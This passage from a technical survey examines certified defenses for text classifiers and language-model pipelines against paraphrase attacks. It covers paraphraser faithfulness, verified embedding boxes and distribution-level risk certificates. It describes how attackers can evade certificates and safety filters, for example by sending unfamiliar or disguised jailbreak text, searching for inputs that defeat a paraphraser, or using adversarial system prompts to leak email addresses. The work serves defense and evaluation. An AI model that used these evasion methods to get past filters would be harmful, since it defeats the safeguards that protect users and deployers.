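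*Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) instead computes the noise from the clean input x and uses the same noise for every altered version x'. The proof is then sound, but it applies to a classifier that a deployed system can't run on x', because setting the noise requires x. The paper argues that smoothing inherently depends on the clean input. Relying on the clean input is reasonable for measuring robustness on a test set, but not for certifying messages from strangers.

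These repairs are hard to carry over to paraphrasers. Limiting how fast S(x) can change would require a distance between texts that tracks meaning, and a proof that the generator respects the limit. The method of Sun and colleagues would require a proof that the generator behaves alike on x' and on every text the attacker could have started from. To state that proof, the defender would need an explicit description of those texts, but the defender used a generator because there was no such description. A memory needs only storage, but it would help only if two wordings of the same request fell within the same stored region.

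### The average and the attacker's choice

The fourth premise concerns what the attacker can find. Suppose that 95% of the texts a system receives are familiar to its paraphraser, which keeps the meaning in 98% of its outputs for them. The other 5% are unfamiliar, and for these it keeps the meaning in only 20%. The average faithfulness is

0.95 × 98% + 0.05 × 20% = 94.1%.

Reporting this figure would be accurate, and ordinary users would mostly get good paraphrases. But the attacker can choose to send only unfamiliar texts and face 20% every time.

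The difference matters a great deal for a vote over seven rewordings. A unanimous vote shows, at the usual confidence, that at most 41% of the generator's outputs change the answer. By the earlier rule, 41% divided by the faithfulness is an upper limit on the share of faithful outputs that change it. At 98% faithfulness the limit is 42%, so most faithful rewordings keep the answer. At 20% faithfulness the result is over 100%, so it doesn't limit the share. At that faithfulness, there is also a 21% chance (0.8⁷) that none of the seven rewordings is faithful, in which case the certificate rests entirely on sentences that don't mean the same as the input.

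Monitoring the average won't reveal the attack. If attackers send 1% of all texts, and all of theirs are unfamiliar, average faithfulness falls only from 94.1% to 93.4%. A test set can also miss the texts on which the paraphraser fails. If one text in a thousand is of a kind the paraphraser can't handle, a random test of 1,000 texts has a 37% chance of containing none. The 20% is also an average over different unfamiliar texts, so a persistent attacker can look for those on which the paraphraser never succeeds.

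Wong and Kolter average their measures of set quality over a test set, as do most of the paraphrasing studies. Averages can support a formal guarantee, but only if the attacker doesn't control which clean inputs occur. Zargarbashi and colleagues provide a precise example. They replace an expensive certificate, which takes about 2,000 runs of the model, with a cheap test that needs one. They set the threshold of the test using 200 to 500 clean inputs, so that

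E[1[h(x') ≠ h(x)] · cert(x')] ≤ α.

The first factor is 1 if the attack changed the answer, and the second is 1 if the test approves x'. So on average, the system approves a successful attack for at most a share α of inputs. The bound holds even if the attacker alters each input in the worst permitted way. But the clean inputs must come from the same distribution as the calibration inputs, and Zargarbashi and colleagues state that the attacker must not control that distribution. They also warn that the error rate can exceed α for rare classes and in some regions of the input space.

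Their experiment on text shows another limit of such a bound. The classifier sorts news articles, and the attacker can insert tokens. The test approved 70.7% of the articles when the attacker could insert one token, but only 4.5% when the attacker could insert five. At the paper's default tolerance, α is 5% of all inputs, so with five insertions the bound would hold even if every approval were wrong.

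Balcan and colleagues propose a measure that takes more account of the attacker. They call a clean input safely reliable if the learner can still issue its guarantee after any change the attacker can make, and they measure the share of such inputs. This share can be high when distance limits the attacker's changes. One example is a linear classifier on normally distributed data with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. If the attacker can move each point by 0.05, and the learner must still guarantee a radius of 0.05 afterwards, the share is at least 80% minus a term that shrinks as the training data grows.

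An equivalent measure for paraphrasers would be the share of clean texts for which the paraphraser works on every rewording the attacker might send. In the invented example, this share would be zero if the attacker could turn any familiar text into an unfamiliar one by switching to slang or a simple cipher, even though average faithfulness would still be 94%.

### Whether better generators and gates are enough

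Two improvements can shrink the weak region. General language models seldom write anything as unrelated to the input as the caption models did, and a gate can reject text that looks unfamiliar. If a gate stops 90% of the unfamiliar texts in the example and none of the familiar ones, average faithfulness among the texts it lets through rises to 97.6%, and users who send unfamiliar text by accident rarely receive a misleading certificate.

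The attacker gains more from being able to try again than from knowing the average. If each unfamiliar text has a 10% chance of passing the gate, independently of the others, 22 attempts give a 90% chance that at least one passes. The paraphraser's faithfulness on that text is still 20%. Limiting the number of attempts would slow the attacker down, unless they can practise on a copy of the same paraphraser and gate. Assuming that the gate stops 90% of unfamiliar texts is also generous, since the perplexity filter tested by Pratap and colleagues flagged none of their fluent attacks.

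The evidence for the fourth premise is uneven, though. Jain and colleagues showed that an attacker with full access to a paraphraser can make it copy its input, and safety-trained models are known to refuse or distort harmful requests. But no study described here measures how hard it is to find such inputs for a current frontier model when the attacker can only send text and read the replies. The attacker's text also has to get the wrong answer from the protected model, and text garbled enough to confuse the paraphraser may not do that. If the paraphraser is a language model that handles nearly everything well, the search could be long. But someone relying on a certificate shouldn't have to estimate how hard the attacker will search.

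### Attackers can leave fixed sets too

Fixed sets don't stop an attacker from choosing a bad x' either. *Breaking certified defenses* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2020) demonstrated this on image classifiers, using altered images that look natural to a person but differ from the originals by more than the certified distance. The classifiers labelled these images wrongly and still issued strong certificates for them. The certificates were technically correct, because every image within the stated radius of the altered one received the same wrong label.

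The table gives the average certified radius for smoothed classifiers at different noise levels.

| Dataset and noise level | Natural images | Altered images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10, 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR10, 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR10, 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR10, 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet, 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet, 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet, 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

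On CIFAR10, the altered images had larger radii than natural ones at every noise level, so a user who took a large radius as a sign of a correct label would have trusted the labels of the altered images more. On ImageNet, the radii were about equal at the lowest noise level and clearly smaller for the altered images at the other two. Deterministic certificates had the same weakness. One family of CIFAR10 classifiers, at the larger of two permitted pixel changes, gave about 33% of the altered images a wrong label with a certificate, and gave 28% to 29% of natural images a correct label with one.

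Cullen and colleagues add that publishing certificates can help an attacker find smaller successful changes, and advise defenders to keep certificates confidential. That advice is hard to follow if the certificate is meant to reassure the person who receives the answer.

A certificate can also be false because of a mistake in the software. Tobler et al. (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found that specially crafted inputs made an earlier certifier wrongly report outputs as robust. They wrote a certifier with a machine-checked proof that its code is correct, which is the right remedy for that kind of failure. It would not have helped against the images of Ghiasi and colleagues, because the certificates for those images were correct.

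So an attacker who may submit anything can defeat the purpose of a certificate over either kind of set. One advantage of being able to check membership without a trained model is still that people can find out afterwards what went wrong. Given an original image and an altered one, anyone can compute the distance between them and see whether the attacker exceeded the permitted change or the certificate was false. If the set came from a paraphraser, the answer would depend on which version of the model ran, with which settings and random seeds, and on how thoroughly someone searched its outputs for the altered text.

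Another advantage of a fixed set is that the attacker can't shrink it by choosing the input. To escape a Levenshtein certificate of radius 2, the attacker has to make at least three edits to the original, however obscure the text. An attacker who faces a paraphraser may need only a small change, if that change makes the paraphraser return a stock sentence.

A defender can also sometimes enforce the condition in a fixed guarantee. Suppose a firm scans its own printed forms and knows from testing that the scanner never misreads more than two characters in a line. A certificate for two edits then covers every scanning error, and the firm doesn't have to evaluate a paraphraser. Similarly, a company that holds the original contract can count the edits in the copy a customer returns, and refuse to rely on the certificate if there are more than two.

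Fixed sets have this clarity, but they are small. "Could I give my two-year-old aspirin?" is four character edits away from "Can I give my two-year-old aspirin?", even though only one word has changed. Abad Rocamora and colleagues could verify only a small share of news predictions even at a distance of two edits, and a larger radius would include more sentences with a different meaning. A certificate for two edits is clear and easy to check, but it almost never covers a request that someone has reworded from scratch.

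## Guarantees that state their assumptions about the paraphraser

A guarantee that covers full rewordings depends on a model or program to generate them. The designers of several recent certificates state this dependence, so readers can tell what has been proved from what requires trusting the generator.

### A bound on how far listed rewordings can move a query

*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* considers a search system that compares a query with stored documents. An encoder E turns the query x into a vector of length 1, and each document has a vector d of length 1. The system returns a document if the inner product ⟨E(x), d⟩ is at least a threshold θ. The tester declares a finite list of rewordings of x, and R²_inv is again the squared distance from E(x) to the farthest of them. The theorem states that for every document and every listed rewording x',

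(⟨E(x), d⟩ − ⟨E(x'), d⟩)² ≤ R²_inv.

The proof uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The difference between the two inner products equals ⟨E(x) − E(x'), d⟩, so its square is at most ||E(x) − E(x')||² · ||d||². The first factor is at most R²_inv by definition, and the second is 1.

Replacing the query with any rewording on the list can therefore change its similarity to a document by at most R_inv. In an invented clinical example in the paper, R²_inv is 0.014 over 50 rewordings, so R_inv is about 0.118. If the threshold is 0.60, a document with a similarity of 0.75 stays in the results under all 50 rewordings. The bound doesn't guarantee this for a document at 0.65.

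Koomullil wrote the theorem in Lean, which can list every assumption that a proof depends on. Apart from Lean's own foundations, this theorem depends on three assumptions. Two are standard facts about inner products, which Koomullil expects to replace with proofs from Lean's mathematical library. The third, ParaphraseOracle, is the assumption that the listed rewordings preserve meaning and that the edits listed as meaning-changing do change it. Koomullil considers it permanent because removing it would require a formal theory of what sentences mean.

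The inequality holds even if the 50 listed texts are not paraphrases. The paraphrase assumption matters only for interpreting the result as robustness to paraphrase. Koomullil accepts this, writing that a miscalibrated paraphraser yields a certificate whose distance is "correct but materially misleading".

The paper is inconsistent about whether the bound also requires the pilot studies' condition Δ² > 0, which means that meaning-changing edits move the vector farther than rewordings do. In one passage the bound doesn't require it, but in a later one the theorem holds "whenever" Δ² > 0. The proof supports the first passage, since it doesn't involve meaning-changing edits. The bound is therefore valid even for the short questions in the pilots, most of which failed the condition.

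The Cauchy–Schwarz step works for any text whose vector lies within R_inv of E(x), whether or not the text is on the list, so an unlisted paraphrase within that radius gets the same protection. But if the condition fails, with Δ² zero or negative, at least one of the meaning-changing edits also lies within the radius. Whenever the theorem guarantees that a document stays in the results for every rewording, it then guarantees the same for that edit. A search for patients who can take a drug and a search for patients who can't could both be guaranteed to return the same document.

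Koomullil also sets conditions for relying on the paraphrase assumption. The input must match the paraphraser's training distribution, and the edits must be of declared kinds. The operator must keep evidence that the paraphraser is accurate, and repeat the evaluation every quarter and whenever the paraphraser changes. Without that evidence, Koomullil considers a deployment unauditable even if Lean accepts all its proofs.

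These are sensible conditions, but the automatic familiarity tests described earlier can't reliably check the one about the training distribution. Koomullil proposes attaching a record to each answer, with a field for whether the input was in scope. A verdict of "certified" requires that field to be true, but the consistency check only reads the value and can't tell whether it is correct. The results of a quarterly evaluation also apply only to the texts tested, which may include nothing like the text an attacker sends the following week.

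### Boxes around a sentence and its variants

Casadio and colleagues verify filters that have to recognise a critical kind of message, such as a question about whether the user is talking to a machine. Their method has five steps:

1. Generate variants of a sentence from the dataset. Some come from rules that add typos or that repeat, drop or reorder words, and others from a language model.
2. Convert the sentence and its variants into vectors with a sentence encoder, and stack the vectors as the rows of a matrix X.
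3. Rotate the vectors so that the directions in which they vary most line up with the coordinate axes.
4. For each coordinate j, record the interval from the smallest to the largest value in that column, [minᵢ Xᵢⱼ, maxᵢ Xᵢⱼ]. Together, these intervals form the box.
5. Train the classifier on the worst points found inside the boxes, then use a verifier to try to prove that every point in each box gets the right label.

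The rotation makes the box fit more tightly. Suppose a sentence and two variants have the vectors (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2). The box around them is a square of area 4, and most of it is far from any of the three points. After a rotation of 45 degrees, all three points lie along one axis and the box has no area. A tighter box contains fewer points that don't correspond to any sentence, and it is easier to verify.

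Size involves a trade-off. The table compares these boxes with fixed-size cubes drawn around each sentence, using a classifier without the special training in step 5. The last column gives the share of newly generated variants that fall inside at least one box or cube.

| Dataset and shape | Shapes verified | New variants inside |
|---|---|---|
| Robot questions, cubes of half-width 0.005 | 88.67% | 1.95% |
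| Robot questions, cubes of half-width 0.05 | 0% | 38.47% |
| Robot questions, boxes around word-level variants | 1.80% | 47.67% |
| Medical queries, cubes of half-width 0.005 | 97.86% | 0.09% |
| Medical queries, cubes of half-width 0.05 | 5.00% | 28.49% |
| Medical queries, boxes around model-written variants | 50.09% | 28.74% |

The smallest cubes are easy to verify but contain almost no new sentences. For medical queries, the boxes contain about as many new variants as the larger cubes, and the verifier succeeds on ten times as many of the boxes. Training on the boxes and using a more precise verifier, Marabou, raised the success rate to 45.12% for the robot questions and 82.24% for the medical queries. Another verifier, αβ-CROWN, reached 88.41% on the medical queries.

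The last column overstates how many rewordings the guarantee covers, because it counts variants inside any box, including boxes the verifier could not prove. For the robot questions, all the new variants were typos or word-level changes such as a repeated word, so the 47.67% doesn't measure coverage of full rewordings. The medical variants included sentences written by a language model, but the same model had supplied the variants for the boxes. Neither figure measures how many rewordings by people would fall inside the boxes.

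Casadio and colleagues build the boxes from dataset sentences before deployment, so the paraphraser never has to process an attacker's text. This protects the boxes from strange input, which could make a box collapse if the system generated new paraphrases for each message. An attacker must instead find a wording outside the boxes, which looks easy, since more than half of the new variants were already outside them.

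### Whether a verified box contains the wrong sentences

The proof shows that the classifier gives one label throughout the box, but not that every sentence in the box deserves that label. Vicuna, for example, reworded a question about whether the user was talking to a human as one about whether someone enjoys conversation. If that rewording is in the box, the proof guarantees that the classifier mislabels it.

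To see how often this happens, Casadio and colleagues asked two annotators to compare 290 variants with their originals, including 50 of Vicuna's rewordings from each dataset. For the robot questions, one annotator judged that the original label still applied to 78% of Vicuna's rewordings, and the other judged that it applied to 70%. For the medical queries, the figures were 88% and 74%, and the annotators marked most of the rest "unsure" rather than wrong. The annotators agreed poorly on individual items, with a correlation of 0.29, where 1 is perfect agreement.

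A paraphrase with a similar meaning didn't always keep the original's label. One original asked whether feeling emotions would "make you a computer or an actual human", and its paraphrase asked whether it would "make it a machine or a person". Both annotators rated the meanings as close, but only the original is about the chatbot.

These rates have a large effect on boxes. If each of five rewordings independently has a 78% chance of keeping the label, all five keep it for only 29% of sentences, and at 70% this falls to 17%. A single rewording that changes the label can enlarge the box in many directions, because each side runs from the smallest value to the largest. Vicuna is an old model, and newer ones would do better on such simple questions, but the same arithmetic applies wherever a newer model is unreliable.

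Casadio and colleagues also tried an automatic filter that keeps a variant only if the cosine similarity between its vector and the original's is above 0.6. The filter kept 67% to 82% of Vicuna's rewordings for the robot questions, depending on the encoder, and 91% to 93% for the medical queries. They acknowledge that the human ratings hardly match these optimistic numbers.

They propose a measure, the embedding error, for testing the boxes directly. Let S₁, …, S_l be the boxes for one class, and let V be the vectors of known sentences that belong to a different class. The embedding error is the share of boxes that contain at least one member of V:

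embedding error = (1/l) Σᵢ 1[V ∩ Sᵢ is not empty].

If 20 of 1,000 boxes contain such a sentence, the error is 2%. The measure catches bad rewordings, which can stretch a box over the wrong sentences, and bad encoders, which can place the wrong sentences inside a good box. But it depends on which sentences the tester collects. Adding sentences to V can raise the error but never lower it, so an error of zero may only mean that the tester didn't collect enough sentences.

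The embedding error also counts only changes of class, so it misses changes of meaning within a class. In the medical dataset, the class contains every medical query, so a question about ibuprofen that falls inside a box built around aspirin doesn't count as an error. That is acceptable for a filter that only has to recognise medical questions, but a system that has to give different answers about the two drugs would need finer labels.

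Casadio and colleagues verify only the class that a filter has to catch, because errors there are safer. If the boxes cover questions that should make a chatbot disclose that it is a machine, a stray sentence inside a box causes an unnecessary disclosure. If they cover messages that a filter should let through, a stray sentence could be a dangerous request that the filter is proven to pass.

### Certificates over a declared distribution of prompts

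A tester can also declare a distribution of prompts and certify how often a model fails on it. Chaudhary and colleagues designed a language in which the tester writes a short program over a graph whose nodes hold items such as questions or concepts. Each run of the program samples part of the graph and turns it into a prompt. The tester then counts the acceptable responses and computes the confidence interval described earlier.

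One of their programs generates driving scenes for models that take both images and text. In scenes with a right turn in the rain, they found that the model Qwen-VL gave incorrect and unsafe responses with a probability of at least 90%. The result applies only to these generated scenes, not to left turns, dry roads, or rainy right turns that look different.

Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, also account for the many responses a model can give to the same prompt. Their verifier builds a tree of possible responses, always extending the most probable unfinished one. It adds up the probabilities of the finished responses that pass a test (A) and of those that fail (B). The true probability of passing lies between A and 1 − B. If A is 0.60 and B is 0.15, for example, it lies between 0.60 and 0.85. They call a prompt risky if the probability of passing is below 0.9, so this prompt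 is certainly risky, even though a quarter of the probability is unresolved.

They then draw prompts at random and compute a confidence interval for the share that the verifier proves risky. In their privacy test, a response fails if it contains one of 3,294 email addresses from Enron's archive. They sampled 300 prompts from a distribution that pairs ordinary requests with adversarial system prompts. For each of the five models tested, at least 42% of the distribution is risky, with 95% confidence. Since each risky prompt reveals an address more than 10% of the time, the average chance of a leak across the distribution is above 4%.

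Prompts that the verifier leaves undecided count as not risky, so the lower end of this interval is also a valid lower limit on the true share of risky prompts. The upper end isn't a valid upper limit on that share, because some undecided prompts may be risky. To show that a model is safe, someone would have to count the prompts proved safe instead.

Both methods require independent draws, but a paraphraser's rewordings of one question tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose a tester picks 50 questions, generates 20 rewordings of each, and finds that the model answers all 1,000 correctly. The earlier limit of 0.3% would apply if the 1,000 results were independent. In the extreme case, where all rewordings of a question share the same result, the test contains only 50 independent results and the limit is 5.8%.

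The interval concerns an average over the declared distribution D. If f(x) is the probability that the model fails on prompt x, that average is

p_D = Σ D(x) f(x).

If users send prompts from a different distribution Q, their failure rate is p_Q = Σ Q(x) f(x), which the test did not measure. A limit on p_D gives a limit on p_Q only with a further assumption, such as that no prompt is more than w times as common under Q as under D. Then p_Q is at most w times p_D. With w = 10, a certified limit of 0.3% on p_D becomes a limit of 3% on p_Q. An attacker who repeatedly sends one failing prompt makes w very large, and if D never produces that prompt, no value of w is large enough.

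The served prompts may differ from the declared ones, so Wadhwa and colleagues suggest that anyone adopting a model recompute its risk under the distribution they will actually serve. Recomputing it is quick, since verifying 300 prompts took under 25 minutes on one graphics processor, or on two for the largest model. A company with records of its customers' questions can do this, but nobody has a representative sample of attacks that don't exist yet. The certificate also covers only particular weights, random sampling at a standard setting, and responses of at most 16 or 32 tokens, depending on the task.

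If the sampling program calls a paraphraser, the paraphraser is part of D. Replacing it with a newer version changes the distribution, so the old interval no longer applies to the prompts the program generates, even if the users and the protected model stay the same.

### What to report for each class of input

Koomullil concludes from the pilot studies that testers should measure Δ² separately for each encoder and each class of input. The same reasoning applies to paraphrasers, because their errors also depend on the kind of text. Useful classes would include ordinary questions, each technical field, each language, code, encoded text, gibberish attacks and fluent jailbreaks.

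Existing papers report something for each of the five items below. The last column lists additions that follow from the failures described so far, though none of these papers proposes them.

| Item | Already reported or specified | Proposed addition |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Casadio and colleagues: human ratings, by dataset and type of variant | A human-checked rate for each class, with a confidence interval and the standard of meaning used |
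| Coverage | Casadio and colleagues: share of new generated variants inside the boxes | Share of rewordings written independently by people that the set contains |
| Diversity | Casadio and colleagues: word overlap between originals and rewordings | Number of distinct outputs per input, and how often they are copies or stock sentences |
| Abstention | Wadhwa and colleagues: number of undecided prompts, by model and task | Share of inputs without a certificate, split into refusals, rejected inputs or rewordings, and failed proofs |
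| Version | Koomullil: a fingerprint of the model version, and a new evaluation when the paraphraser changes | The paraphraser's own version, instructions and sampling settings |

The abstention rate can be high even in careful work. On insecure code, Wadhwa and colleagues' verifier left 143 of 300 prompts undecided for Qwen3-4B, one of the smaller models. Without that figure, a reader might assume that every prompt not proved risky was safe.

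The items need to be reported together because improving one can hide a problem with another. For example, a paraphraser that only copied fluent jailbreaks would have perfect faithfulness on them and perhaps a low abstention rate, but the diversity figure would show that it wasn't rewording them.

Reporting by class also takes more checking than reporting a single average. If a reviewer checks 59 randomly chosen rewordings from a class, each of a different input, and finds no errors, the class's faithfulness is above 95% with 95% confidence. Showing that it is above 99% takes about 300 checks without an error. These figures are still averages within the class, so a report should also give the results for the worst inputs testers could find.

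A deployed system also has to decide which class an incoming text belongs to, and an attacker may disguise a jailbreak as an ordinary question. The report should state how the system assigns classes and how often it misclassifies hostile text. If a text fits none of the tested classes, the system should withhold the certificate and record an abstention.
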